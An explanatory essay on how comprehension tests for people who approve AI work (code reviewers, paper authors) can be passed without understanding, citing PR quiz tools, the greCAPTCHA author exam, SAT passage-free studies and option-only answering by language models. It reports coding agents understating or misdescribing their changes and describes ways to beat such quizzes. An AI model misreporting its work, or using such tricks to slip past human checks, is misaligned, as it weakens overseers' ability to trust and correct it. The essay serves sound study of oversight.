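# How comprehension tests for overseers can be passed without understanding

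## What a comprehension test for an overseer measures

A comprehension test for an overseer checks whether someone who approves an AI system's work understands it. The overseer is whoever must approve or reject a verdict and answer for that decision, usually a person, though an AI system can act for one. A verdict is a conclusion with its supporting reasons, such as a research finding, a medical recommendation or a code change judged safe. The assistant is the AI system that prepares the verdict or helps the overseer judge it. Comprehension tests can fail people who understand, and they usually complain. False passes, in which someone passes without the understanding that the test should show, attract less notice because neither the overseer nor the employer has a reason to investigate.

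### Approving a code change

Suppose an engineer works for a company that sells payroll software. A coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands by itself, has written a change that lets a client firm's administrators download their staff's payslips in bulk. Requests for up to 500 payslips produce a file at once. Larger requests go to an overnight job, which builds the file and emails a link. The agent's report states that all tests pass, that only administrators can reach the payslips because both routes check permissions first, and that the change is therefore safe to release. The engineer can approve the change or send it back.

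Errors in such a change can be hard to see. GitHub's guide for reviewers, *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them*, warns of code that compiles and passes every test but is wrong. One of its examples is a missing permission check on a branch that the tests never reach. In the payroll change, that would be an overnight job that builds the file for anyone who asks. Reviewers can't rely on the agent's report instead of reading the code. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found that agents sometimes understate the scope of their changes or describe changes they never made, although serious mismatches affected only 1.7% of the pull requests (proposed changes awaiting review) in its sample.

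When an engineer approves a change, the record shows the approval but not what the engineer understood. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,212 pull requests at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written, and each reviewer handled roughly twice as many as before. The share that received a human review with a written comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share with a silent human approval stayed near 50%. A silent approval may follow an hour of close reading or a glance at the title. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), which examined agent-written changes on GitHub, counted every change without comments as unreviewed because its data could not distinguish a silent approval from no review at all.

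He and colleagues found no rise in the share of pull requests that undo earlier work, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They caution that this measure misses many defects. It also covers only the code, which can be sound even when nobody who approved it could explain why.

Things other than the code also affect reviewers' judgments. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code under randomly varied labels. The engineers rated identical code as better when the label named a senior author. Some left no comments, even on code with bugs the researchers had planted, until the researchers required at least one. Care in one part of the job also doesn't always carry over to the rest. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues,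 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a command, without close review.

Engineers who work alongside an agent, rather than just receiving its output, may still understand the result poorly. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) studied 54 computer science students who built a small web game. Some used an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that supplied only short generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent users met more of the requirements in less time, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. Among the agent users, students who approved each file separately averaged 78% on the questions, against 62% for those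 who let edits through automatically. However, those two groups had only seven and six members, and the more careful group already knew more about web programming.

Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025), in *Faster but Not Wiser*, found a similar pattern among 15 graduate students who added features to an unfamiliar program. When the students used GitHub's Copilot assistant, their code passed more tests, but their comprehension scores did not improve significantly. The sample is small, and every student worked without Copilot first, so practice may have affected the comparison. Still, both experiments count against treating working code as proof that its owner understands it.

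If the payroll engineer understood the change, they could do three things that a signature does not demonstrate. They could find any fault in the change. They could explain why the conclusion holds by tracing how each route reaches a permission check before it touches a payslip. They could also foresee when the conclusion would fail, for instance if an administrator loses that role after the evening's check but before the link arrives. Philosophers who write about explanation widely agree that a person can have an accurate explanation without understanding it, as after rote memorisation. Many of them think what is missing is this last kind of reasoning, about what would follow if things were different.

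### Four forms of test

Each of the following forms tries to draw out those abilities in a different way:

- Planted flaw: someone inserts an error on purpose to see whether the overseer finds it. "This copy of the change may let an ordinary employee download other people's payslips. If it does, where?"
- Paraphrase: the overseer restates the verdict in the overseer's own words. "Why can nobody except an administrator get hold of the payslips?"
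- Prediction: the overseer says what the system would decide in a new or altered case. "If the emailed link worked for anyone who had it, would the agent still report the change as safe?"
- Questioning: the overseer answers questions about the verdict, often multiple-choice ones. "What happens when an administrator asks for 600 payslips?"

Planting a flaw most directly tests whether the overseer can find errors, and asking for a paraphrase tests whether they can give reasons. Asking for a prediction comes close to testing whether they can foresee failure. But the engineer might correctly predict that the agent would still call the change safe, and also know that the agent would be wrong. A correct prediction of the agent's decision is evidence that the engineer understands the agent, but they may not understand the payroll code.

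Programming researchers have long used similar methods. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) lists studies in which programmers answered questions about a program, described what it does, edited it or fixed its bugs, and others in which they rated how well they understood it. The choice of question can change the result. Balepur and colleagues asked four types of question, and the agent users did worse on all but one, which asked how the website would behave if a given piece of code changed.

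Some software teams can already install a test that asks questions about a code change. dkamm's *PR Quiz* is a free GitHub add-on that has an AI model write a multiple-choice quiz on a change after a reviewer approves it. By default it skips changes of under 100 lines and allows three attempts within ten minutes, and it can block release until the reviewer passes. *I built a merge gate that quizzes developers on their own code*, by IslandBytes, describes a similar tool for the person who submits the change. It looks stricter because all three questions must be answered correctly, but it allows unlimited retries, with new questions only when the code changes.

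### A minimum level of understanding

Such a test could require the minimum understanding that Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe in *Position*. Below this minimum, they argue, a person can still press the button but can no longer govern what the system does. They call it the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. For a particular field, role and way of using AI, it is the least understanding a person needs to check outputs beyond surface plausibility, reconstruct the reasoning under time pressure, and recognise when a case has crossed a boundary and needs escalation. These capacities correspond closely to the payroll engineer's three abilities. Lin and colleagues hold that strength in one capacity cannot make up for lacking another, so an engineer who explains permission checks well but would overlook a missing check is below the threshold.

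Lin and colleagues argue that people can sink below it because AI output arrives finished. People who receive a complete solution can skip stating assumptions and trying awkward cases, which they would have to do if they built it themselves. Fluent prose also encourages them to stop checking once the answer sounds right. Nobody notices the loss while the assistant works well, but it becomes apparent when something unusual happens and someone has to work out which assumption failed. Lin and colleagues therefore expect oversight to collapse abruptly at some point rather than weaken steadily as people delegate more work.

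Lin and colleagues call for checks without real-time assistance, because a score earned with the assistant's help does not show whether the overseer can still reason when the assistant is absent, late or itself in dispute. Under their proposal, people may still use AI tools in their daily work. For software engineers, Lin and colleagues suggest diagnosing deliberately inserted bugs, explaining which conditions the code must always preserve, and tracing the causes of past incidents.

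Lin and colleagues dispute the objection that better AI will make human understanding unnecessary. They argue that a more reliable system gives people fewer occasions to practise, and so leaves them less prepared for the rare failure that matters. This argument is persuasive where a prepared person could do something about the failure. It is weaker for work that no available person could follow even with practice, and for such work Lin and colleagues recommend narrowing the human role or moving the responsibility elsewhere. They also concede that checks can become a formality. People learn to type whatever gets them past the prompt when their employer rewards speed.

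Lin and colleagues argue for their proposal but do not test it experimentally. Their curve of understanding falling below the threshold is an illustration without data, and they do not measure where the threshold lies in any job or show that the collapse is sudden. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses their principle in a procedure for AI laboratories. Anyone applying the procedure has to choose a test and a pass mark, and needs to know how often people below the threshold would pass anyway.

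### What a pass shows

Let u be the share of test-takers who understand the verdict, p the pass rate of those who do, and q the pass rate of those who do not. Then

share of passers who understand = up / (up + (1 − u)q)

The numerator counts the people who understand and pass, and the denominator counts everyone who passes. Suppose 100 engineers take the test, with u = 0.6 and p = 0.9. Sixty of them understand the change, and 54 of those pass. If q = 0.2, eight of the other 40 also pass, so 54 of the 62 passers understand, or 87%. If q = 0.6, 24 of the other 40 pass, and the share falls to 54 of 78, or 69%. An employer who trusted all 100 without a test would be right about 60% of them, so the weaker test improves on that by nine percentage points. If q equals p, passing gives no information about whether an engineer understands the change.

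The same formula can be written as odds to separate the effect of the test from the makeup of the group taking it. The odds that someone who passes understands are u/(1 − u) multiplied by p/q. The test contributes only the ratio p/q, which is 4.5 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. A pass therefore gives less assurance when fewer people in the group understand, even if the test hasn't changed. If only 20% of a team understand, for example, only 53% of those who pass the better test (p = 0.9, q = 0.2) will understand. If agents reduce understanding in companies as they did among Balepur and colleagues' students, employers will get less assurance from the tests they already have.

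Seemingly minor administrative rules, such as a limit on retries, can change q a lot. Suppose each of the three questions in IslandBytes's gate has four options. There are 64 possible sets of answers, so with unlimited retries, a patient person who understands nothing is certain to pass. With a limit of three attempts, someone guessing blindly would have a 3 in 64 chance of passing, or about 5%. But few overseers would have to guess blindly. If a quick look at the agent's report rules out two options on every question, eight combinations remain, and the chance of passing within three attempts rises to 3 in 8, or about 38%.

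Test designers can estimate q by giving the questions to people who could not understand the material. Balepur and colleagues had two students answer 12 of their questions without seeing the code they were about. The students got 38% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so the wording apparently did not give the answers away. This check is rough because it used only two people and 12 questions. It is also easy for a test to pass, since a real overseer who has skimmed the report knows more than someone who has seen nothing.

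Some tests give a score but have no fixed pass mark. For these tests, researchers often report the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who understands outscores a randomly chosen person who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means the test separates the two groups perfectly.

### Cheating and honest mistakes

Some false passes involve cheating. IslandBytes's gate hides its answer key in the comment that contains the questions, in an encoding that anyone can reverse with a standard tool. An engineer can cheat by decoding the key, or by pasting the questions into a chatbot when the rules require unaided answers. The gate checks that the answers come from the account of the person who submitted the change, so it rejects answers posted by colleagues or bots, but it cannot detect whether that person used a chatbot.

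In other cases nobody intends anything wrong. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, points out that programmers who worked on unfamiliar code without AI had to understand it, or their changes would not work. A reviewer of AI-written code that has passed its tests can approve it without understanding it, and may do so while sincerely believing they understand it. Spinellis cites psychological research in which people greatly overrated how well they understood everyday devices. This belief matters more as reviewers rely on it more. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners and found that 55.2% considered their own reasoning through critical cases sufficient evidence for approving an AI-written change, compared with 28.5% for a human-written one. People do have some awareness of the gaps in their understanding,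 however. Balepur and colleagues' agent users rated their understanding lower than the chatbot users did, and the students' ratings tracked their actual scores.

Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, draws a similar distinction for university mathematics. An examiner sets a task, observes a performance and infers a competence, and AI has shown that the performance was already weak evidence of the competence. Rules against using AI address who produced the performance, but they don't fix a task that people can do without the competence.

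The same holds for the payroll engineer, who could read the agent's report carefully, believe it, and explain in fresh words that both routes check permissions before touching any payslip. Many examiners would accept that answer, even if the overnight job contains no check and the engineer never opened the file. A supervised room with no internet connection would stop someone from decoding an answer key, but this engineer would pass there too. To catch the mistake, an examiner would have to ask something different, such as which line of the overnight job checks permissions.

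## An AI-written exam for the authors of research papers

A researcher who submits a paper that an AI system largely wrote is in much the same position as the payroll engineer. The paper is the verdict, and by signing it the researcher answers for its claims. In August 2026 Nihar Shah, an editor-in-chief of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), checked whether some authors could explain what they had signed. *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Shah picked ten submissions that the journal was about to reject without review and invited their authors to talk. Authors turned up for seven of them. In one case they answered every question, in three they could explain the main idea but struggled with technical details, and in three they could not answer basic questions, such as where the paper supported the claims in its abstract. In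 two of those last three cases, the authors later sent written answers, which a detector of AI text rated as 100% AI.

These papers were already headed for rejection, so they are weak evidence about researchers in general. Other papers also show signs that nobody read them closely before submission. Shah (2026), in *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, lists conference submissions in which the results are described as placeholders, with instructions to replace them with real measurements. Shah cautions that such statements don't prove that AI was involved or that anyone meant to deceive.

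The interviews took Shah 20 to 25 hours for eight papers, which is far too slow for a journal whose submissions have tripled in a year. He and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University have since built an automated alternative. *greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that writes and grades an exam for each author about their own paper. The name combines the GRE, an American exam for graduate school applicants, with the CAPTCHA puzzles that websites use to keep out bots.

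### Capacity to verify

Payan and colleagues designed the exam to measure "capacity to verify", the knowledge and reasoning a person needs to critically assess the claims, methods and evidence behind their own contributions to a paper. The two parts of this capacity are comprehension, which means understanding the content and what it rests on, and justification, which means explaining and evaluating the choices behind the work. Someone needs this capacity to check a paper, but having it does not show that they did check, or that the paper is correct. The author who answered all of Shah's questions had made a serious error in one of the paper's main claims, and later admitted it.

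To take the exam, an author uploads a paper and describes their part in it. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then writes the questions and a marking scheme for each. The author answers under supervision with the paper open, and an automated grader gives each answer a score from 0 to 100. There are four types of questions.

Each planted-error question gives several versions of a fact from the paper, and the author picks the one the paper reports. In one question, the author had to identify which of four survey scales (autonomy, privacy, fairness or transparency) had a reliability score of 0.82.

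For the other three families of questions, authors write their own answers. In unstated-rationale questions, they explain why a design choice makes sense when the paper doesn't say. In one study, people saw two scenarios without sensors before four with them, and the author had to justify this fixed order over shuffling all six. In background-knowledge questions, authors explain a concept that the paper uses without defining, such as a particular statistical test, and why it matters for the results. In failure-mode questions, they describe a realistic condition under which the method or main finding would fail, and explain the mechanism. For a study in which learners preferred computer-generated hints to a teacher's help, the author had to say when that preference might weaken or reverse.

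These families overlap with the payroll engineer's three abilities. Unstated-rationale questions test whether someone can give reasons, and failure-mode questions test whether they can foresee when a conclusion would fail. Planted-error questions don't test whether they can find faults, because the false versions appear only as answer options beside the true one. An author could match every figure to the paper without being able to tell whether any of them was wrong.

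### Results by question family

Payan and colleagues tested the exam on 31 researchers in Pittsburgh, most of them doctoral students. Each participant took one exam on a paper they had helped write and another on an unfamiliar paper, and about half took the exam on their own paper first. Each exam had eight questions, two from each family, and lasted at most 15 minutes. The unfamiliar papers were recent, little known and meant to match the participants' own in difficulty. About half the participants received one from their own field, and the rest received one from a distant field. Payan and colleagues emailed participants the unfamiliar paper a day ahead but did not tell them exactly what the exam was for.

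Participants averaged 49.7 on their own papers and 27.2 on the unfamiliar ones. The AUC for telling own-paper scores from unfamiliar-paper scores was 0.90. The averages for each family, with unanswered questions counted as zero, were as follows:

| Question family | Own paper | Unfamiliar paper | Left unanswered, own | Left unanswered, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error | 85.5 | 71.0 | 3% | 18% |
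| Unstated rationale | 36.8 | 14.5 | 6% | 19% |
| Background knowledge | 41.8 | 17.7 | 10% | 21% |
| Failure mode | 34.5 | 5.7 | 5% | 32% |

On their own, the planted-error questions had an AUC of 0.595, barely better than chance. When Payan and colleagues left them out of the score, the exam's AUC rose to 0.934.

### Looking up the answer

The planted-error questions failed because participants could search the paper for the answers. Someone who doesn't know what a reliability score is can still find the scale with a score of 0.82 by searching the PDF for "0.82" and reading the line where it appears. Several participants mentioned this shortcut in their interviews.

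Payan and colleagues had tried to prevent it. Their instructions told the AI model to leave section and table numbers out of the questions, and to write wrong options so plausible that a stranger would have to locate and read the relevant passage. They also told it to avoid options that people could guess from their wording or length. But with a search function, locating the passage takes seconds. One precaution may even have helped the searchers. The model had to choose facts that appear exactly once in the paper, so that strangers would have no second place to check, but such facts are also the easiest to search for because there are no other passages to sift through.

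The small gap that remained came mostly from questions that participants skipped or did not reach. Of the planted-error questions they answered, participants got 53 of 60 (88%) right on their own papers and 44 of 51 (86%) right on the unfamiliar ones. Payan and colleagues found no significant difference between these scores. They recommend dropping the multiple-choice questions from future versions.

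Keeping the planted-error questions would make a pass mark hard to set. They were two of the eight questions, so anyone who looked up both answers would score 25 out of 100 without writing anything about the paper. On the unfamiliar papers, participants averaged 27 points, and almost 18 of those came from these two questions.

The instructions for the other families dealt with lookup more directly, by asking for things that the paper does not contain. For background knowledge, the model had to discard any concept defined in the paper. For failure modes, it could not use limitations stated in the paper, and the marking scheme gave no credit for remarks that would fit almost any study, such as that the sample is small. Someone who has only skimmed a paper, or who writes fluently about research in general, tends to make such remarks. Participants scored zero on 81% of the failure-mode questions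 about unfamiliar papers, although they left many of those blank.

These rules also made the exam harder for real authors, who scored zero on 40% of the failure-mode questions about their own work. An author who had thought carefully about a study's limits and listed them all in the paper would have to come up with a new one, with less than two minutes per question.

### High and low scorers

One participant, a master's student, had an AI system explain the whole unfamiliar paper before the exam. The student scored 1.3 on that exam, against 51 on the exam about their own paper. Payan and colleagues offer this as evidence that the exam is hard to get around. The result does suggest that one AI walkthrough leaves someone unable to answer deeper questions. But each correct multiple-choice answer was worth 12.5 points, so the student cannot have got either of the planted-error questions right,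 though most participants did so on unfamiliar papers. Anyone determined to pass would have started with those two questions. The student's score therefore shows little about how someone using AI help would do if they seriously tried to pass.

A doctoral student prepared for five minutes and scored 50.6 on the unfamiliar paper, against 53.1 on their own. The unfamiliar paper was close to their research area, and they scored 76 on its failure-mode questions, compared with 45 for their own paper. The exam failed as a test of authorship in this case, but it may have worked as a test of understanding, because someone who knows a field well can sometimes see quickly where a new study in it would break down.

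Three junior researchers scored lower on their own papers than on the unfamiliar ones. Payan and colleagues think this probably reflects a real lack of understanding, but their interviews suggest other causes too. One researcher accepted that the exam had found real gaps and asked for a copy of the questions, but had also spent half the time on the first question. Another ran short of time and made a typing error that affected the answer. The third scored 22.9, less than a stranger could get by looking up two answers. This participant protested, "I made this up myself," because the grader had rejected their explanation of something they had devised.

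Other participants also found the marking too strict. Sixteen of the 31 disagreed with some part of it, and 23 were unsure how much detail they needed to give. One said they didn't know whether to write for a first-year student or a professor. The automated grader checked answers against a list of expected points, so a correct answer could lose marks for leaving out something the author thought too obvious to mention. Payan and colleagues want future versions to state the expected level of detail and to accept correct answers that are not in the marking scheme.

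Payan and colleagues report that, at best, their exam mistakes around 20% of authors for non-authors, which they blame mainly on the marking scheme. They call this error a false positive, but it is the opposite of a false pass. If authors stand for people who understand, then p, the pass rate of those who understand, is about 0.8.

The AUC also limits how high q, the pass rate of those who do not understand, could have been at the same pass mark. Any author who fails has a lower score than any non-author who passes, so these pairs always count against the exam:

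AUC ≤ 1 − (1 − p)q

With an AUC of 0.90 and p = 0.8, q can be at most 0.5. If the two sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, q would be about 0.17.

### Authors as a substitute for people who understand

These estimates assume that authors understand their papers and non-authors do not, but either assumption can be wrong. Shah met authors who could not explain papers they had written alone. In the experiment, one participant admitted not fully understanding statistics that a mentor had helped with, and scored zero on background knowledge. Three others were asked about parts of the work that their co-authors had done. The doctoral student who prepared for five minutes, meanwhile, may have understood the unfamiliar paper quite well. If such mislabeling were the only problem, the exam would probably be better at detecting understanding than its AUC suggests.

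But authors also remember doing the work, an advantage that has little to do with judging it. One participant described a question about an algorithm that only they could have answered, and said the detail didn't matter for any of the paper's big conclusions. Payan and colleagues conclude from the interviews that deep questions about minor details give the best evidence of capacity to verify. Such questions may be a good way to identify who did the work, but an overseer of an AI system has no memories of doing it. To find out whether the exam would suit overseers, researchers would have to compare people who had studied an unfamiliar paper properly with people who had only skimmed it.

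The experiment did not include that comparison, and few participants studied the unfamiliar paper for long. Nine of the 31 reported no preparation, the median preparation time was five minutes, and only one person spent more than half an hour. Participants received $30 for their time and had nothing to gain from passing. It is therefore not surprising that they left 23% of the questions on unfamiliar papers unanswered, compared with 6% on their own papers.

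Lack of effort doesn't account for the whole gap. On the failure-mode questions they did answer, participants still averaged about 36 on their own papers and 8 on the unfamiliar ones. The other two written families also showed clear differences after Payan and colleagues removed unanswered questions. But an answer typed after five minutes' reading is a poor guide to what someone could write after a week of preparation.

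Payan and colleagues also conclude that the exam separates understanding of a particular paper from general knowledge of its field, because participants from the same field did not score significantly higher than outsiders on unfamiliar papers. With only 16 insiders and 15 outsiders, the comparison is too imprecise to establish this. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 12.8-point advantage for insiders to a 6.5-point advantage for outsiders, and the former would be more than half the gap between scores on participants' own papers and on unfamiliar ones. Payan and colleagues reply that the sample was large enough to detect differences between own and unfamiliar papers, but those differences were larger, and each participant took both exams, which makes that comparison more sensitive. Insiders did tend to score higher on background knowledge, as one would expect.

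### Using the exam at a journal

Authors will soon have a strong reason to prepare. TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026) announces that from January 2027 the journal will ask some authors to take an interview through greCAPTCHA before their papers go to full review. Payan and colleagues warn that a failed exam does not by itself show that an author lacks the capacity to verify, and that institutions should not treat it as proof of misconduct. Many of their participants wanted a human to review uncertain cases, or a way to contest the marks.

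Twelve participants thought the exam would be hard to prepare for without having written the paper, but most of them had barely prepared for theirs. Payan and colleagues have published the instructions that generate the questions, so an author could give them to an AI system along with the paper, produce dozens of practice questions and memorise good answers. Some authors who did this would learn their papers properly, which Payan and colleagues hope the exam will encourage. One participant said that an author with a generated paper would have to learn what was in it and then study the literature behind it. Other authors might learn only enough to recognise the usual questions. Nobody in the experiment prepared in this way, so it can't show which would be more common. A better experiment would be to pay non-authors to pass, give them a week with an AI tutor, and then question them about the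 paper in a form they had not practised.

The value of a pass also depends on whom the journal tests. Suppose editors choose 100 authors whose papers look suspicious, and only 30 of them understand what they submitted. With p = 0.8, 24 of those 30 pass and six fail despite understanding their papers. If q = 0.17, about 12 of the other 70 also pass, so two thirds of those who pass understand their papers. If q = 0.5, 35 of the 70 pass, and only 24 of the 59 who pass, or 41%, understand their papers. Both values of q come from people who had little reason to prepare, and coaching could raise q further.

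## Reading tests that can be answered without the text

Participants in the greCAPTCHA experiment had to search the paper to answer its planted-error questions, but some test questions can be answered from their wording alone. Test designers can find such questions by measuring the no-text baseline, which is the score of a person or program that never sees the material. The answers two students gave about code they had never seen were a small example of such a baseline. By 1990, psychologists had already made larger measurements using a well-known American exam.

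### Students without the passages

The SAT, which American colleges use in admissions, included a reading section with multiple-choice questions about short passages. In *Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT*, Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990) gave 197 college students such questions without the passages, in two experiments. The students scored well above chance. According to a Roanoke Times editorial, *Reading Part/Guessers May Do OK on SAT Test* (1991), students in Katz's tests got 38% of the questions right on the SAT then in use and 43% on a revised version due in 1994. Blind guessing would average 20%.

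An advantage of 18 percentage points on each question can greatly raise the chance of passing a short test. Suppose a quiz has ten questions with five options each, and the pass mark is six. Someone guessing blindly passes about 0.6% of the time. Someone with a 38% chance on each question passes about 13% of the time, which is about 20 times as often.

In Katz and colleagues' experiments, students with higher verbal SAT scores also tended to score higher when they answered the questions without the passages. *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I* found a strong correlation of the same kind on the revised exam, and judged more than 60% of its questions flawed. This correlation should worry an employer testing overseers, because the people most likely to pass without reading the text are articulate and well informed, and few employers would suspect them.

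In *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, Powers and Wilson (1993) gave verbally able students at eight secondary schools questions like those planned for the revised exam, without the passages, and asked how they chose their answers. Education Week (1994) reported that the 350 students did better than chance but worse than students who had read the passages. The most common strategies, which were also the most successful, were to choose answers consistent with the other questions and to reconstruct the passage's main theme from the whole set of questions.

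Freedle and Kostin (1996), in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*, found that people guessed a larger share of answers correctly when there were more questions about the same missing passage. A quiz on the payroll change would have this weakness if it included a question about which line of the overnight job checks permissions, because that would give away the answer to another question about whether the job checks them. Adding questions usually makes a lucky pass less likely, but the benefit shrinks if the new questions help people answer the old ones.

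### Programs that saw half of each pair

In 2018, two groups of AI researchers found a similar problem in a popular test for language programs. Each item is a pair of sentences, and the program has to say whether, if the first is true, the second must be true (entailment), might be true (neutral) or cannot be true (contradiction). A program that sees only the second sentence should rarely be able to tell.

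Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple program that used only the words and two-word phrases in the second sentence of each pair. On SNLI, a collection of about 550,000 pairs, it classified 67% of test pairs correctly, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 34%. On MultiNLI, which draws on more varied writing, it scored about 53%, against 35% for the most common answer. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tried a neural network on only the second sentences of ten such collections. It scored higher than always giving the most common answer on six of them, and scored 69% on SNLI.

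Gururangan and colleagues trace these results to the way people wrote the sentences. SNLI's creators showed online workers a photo caption and asked them to write one sentence for each relation. Workers who wanted to finish quickly seem to have settled on a few recipes. One caption described a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The sentences written for it were:

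| Relation | Second sentence | Recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | "There are at least three people on a loading dock." | Make the caption vaguer |
| Neutral | "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family." | Add a purpose |
| Contradiction | "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." | Insert a negative |

Someone who understands the caption can recognise the contradiction because selling sticks means taking money for them. But workers used the same recipes for thousands of captions, so a program can learn that "not" usually signals a contradiction and ignore the caption. Poliak and colleagues measured how strongly each word gives the answer away:

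p(contradiction | word) = appearances of the word in contradictions / all its appearances

In one count of words in SNLI, "nobody" appeared 52 times, always in a contradiction. "Sleeping" appeared 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions, because a sleeping person can't be doing most of the things that people do in photographs. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still puts "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" at the top of its list of words that mark SNLI's contradictions.

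Sentence length was another clue to the answer. Workers often wrote entailed sentences by deleting words from the caption, so these tended to be short. Neutral sentences were longer because workers added purposes. The instructions may have encouraged these strategies. Their sample entailed sentence replaced two running dogs with "animals outdoors", and their sample neutral sentence said that some puppies were running to catch a stick.

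Checking the items one at a time would not have revealed any of this, because each sentence in the table is a correct example of its relation, and the clue appears only in the pattern across many items. Similarly, someone who writes three or four quiz questions a week could easily miss that the right answer is nearly always the longest.

Gururangan and colleagues also tested three more advanced programs that saw both sentences. The best one scored 93% on the SNLI pairs that the simple program had got right and 73% on those it had got wrong. The researchers conclude that the advanced programs relied heavily on tells. The gap suggests this, but pairs without an obvious tell may also be harder to reason about, and 73% is still far above chance.

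### Questions without their passages

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, looked for the same weakness in five collections of reading questions for AI systems. They trained existing programs on the original passages and questions, then on versions in which either the passage or the question was useless. For example, they replaced passages with gibberish that still contained the possible answers, or attached questions to the wrong passages.

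In one collection based on children's books, the program reads 20 sentences and fills in a word missing from the next. When the missing word was a verb, one program scored 56% without the 20 sentences and 53% with them, apparently because the rest of the incomplete sentence contained as much information as it could use. In bAbI, a set of 20 simple reasoning tasks, the program scored over 50% on 14 tasks when it had the passage but not the right question.

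Two collections were harder to answer without the passage. In SQuAD, the program must pick out the stretch of the passage that answers the question. It scored 79 out of 100 on a measure of overlap with the correct answer when it had the passage, but only 4 without it. In a collection of CNN news stories, the creators had replaced people's names with arbitrary labels, so knowing about the people did not help. Removing the passage lowered the program's score there from 78% to 26%.

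SQuAD's format prevents guessing, but people can still find answers by searching the text, as they could with the planted-error questions. So a low score without the text shows that people need the text to answer a question, but not that they need to understand it.

### Answering from the options alone

Many current tests of language models have no passage, only a question and a list of options, so researchers hide the question instead and show the model only the options. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tried this on 12 models with 1,000 questions from each of three popular tests. All the models scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 56% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

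The options in a professional exam can reveal even more. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) studied 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's exam for appeal court judges. One question is about what a child under 14 may do without an adult. The correct option is "minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one changes "minor" to "various". Someone who knows the civil code can recognise the real legal phrase without seeing the question. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, got 38% right from the options alone.

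A score above chance can also come from a habit of choosing one position. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, scored 29% on a subset of 8,128 questions, but it picked option A 92% of the time, and A was correct for 29% of them. To correct for this, Ovcharov calculates what each model's habit would earn by itself:

habit score = Σ (share of guesses in a position × share of correct answers in that position)

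For Llama this comes to 28.7%, so the content of the options was almost no help to it. GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% on the same questions, compared with a habit score of 25%.

The exam has been public since 2024, so models might remember it. To check, Ovcharov hid a wrong option and asked three models to reproduce it. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact words in 8.6% of cases, but when it saw only the options, it did no better on the questions it seemed to remember than on the others. GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern. Memory is therefore unlikely to be the main reason models can answer from the options alone, although Ovcharov did not run this check on GPT-5.6.

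Questions written by AI systems also contain clues to their answers. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) repeated the sentence-pair experiment with sentences written by three language models. Simple programs could again classify the pairs from the second sentence alone. Programs trained on one model's sentences also did much better on other models' sentences than on human ones, which suggests that the models' writing shares patterns. Ovcharov had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write new wrong options for 113 exam questions. It scored 38% from the options alone, compared with 27% with human-written wrong options, but the sample is too small to establish a difference. AI-written quizzes such as dkamm's could have both problems, and developers who take them every week would have many chances to learn the model's patterns.

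### Shortcut or inference

Researchers disagree about whether these scores reveal a flaw in the test. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) attributes them to shortcuts. It reports that a small language model trained only on the options reached 83% on a two-option version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The wrong options therefore differ from the right ones in a regular way that a program can learn.

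Balepur and colleagues reply that a good score without the question can also come from real skill. They sorted 180 written explanations from three models by strategy. Some models used crude cues, such as picking 1.5 because it looked like the messiest number. More often they recalled relevant facts, ruled out false options or tried to work out what the question was. When a model guessed the hidden question on ARC, its guess matched the original in 83% of the cases where it then answered correctly and 9% of those where it answered wrongly. A model's explanation may not describe how it chose its answer, and Balepur and colleagues treat the explanations only as soft evidence. *BenchMarker* (2026) describes a tool based on guessing the question, in which one AI model answers from the options and guesses the missing question, and another judges how close the guess came.

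The argument over the SAT was similar. Katz's group had concluded from the high correlation between scores with and without the passages that abilities other than understanding the passage contributed substantially to the scores. A College Board scientist told the Roanoke Times that reading comprehension includes deriving meaning from the questions and answers, so it was no surprise that students could infer some of the answers. Freedle and Kostin argued that people look for a coherent theme whether or not they have the passage, which would explain the correlation. They had also found that features of the passages predicted how hard the questions were much better than features of the questions did. Katz's group answered Freedle and Kostin in *The SAT Reading Task in Question*.

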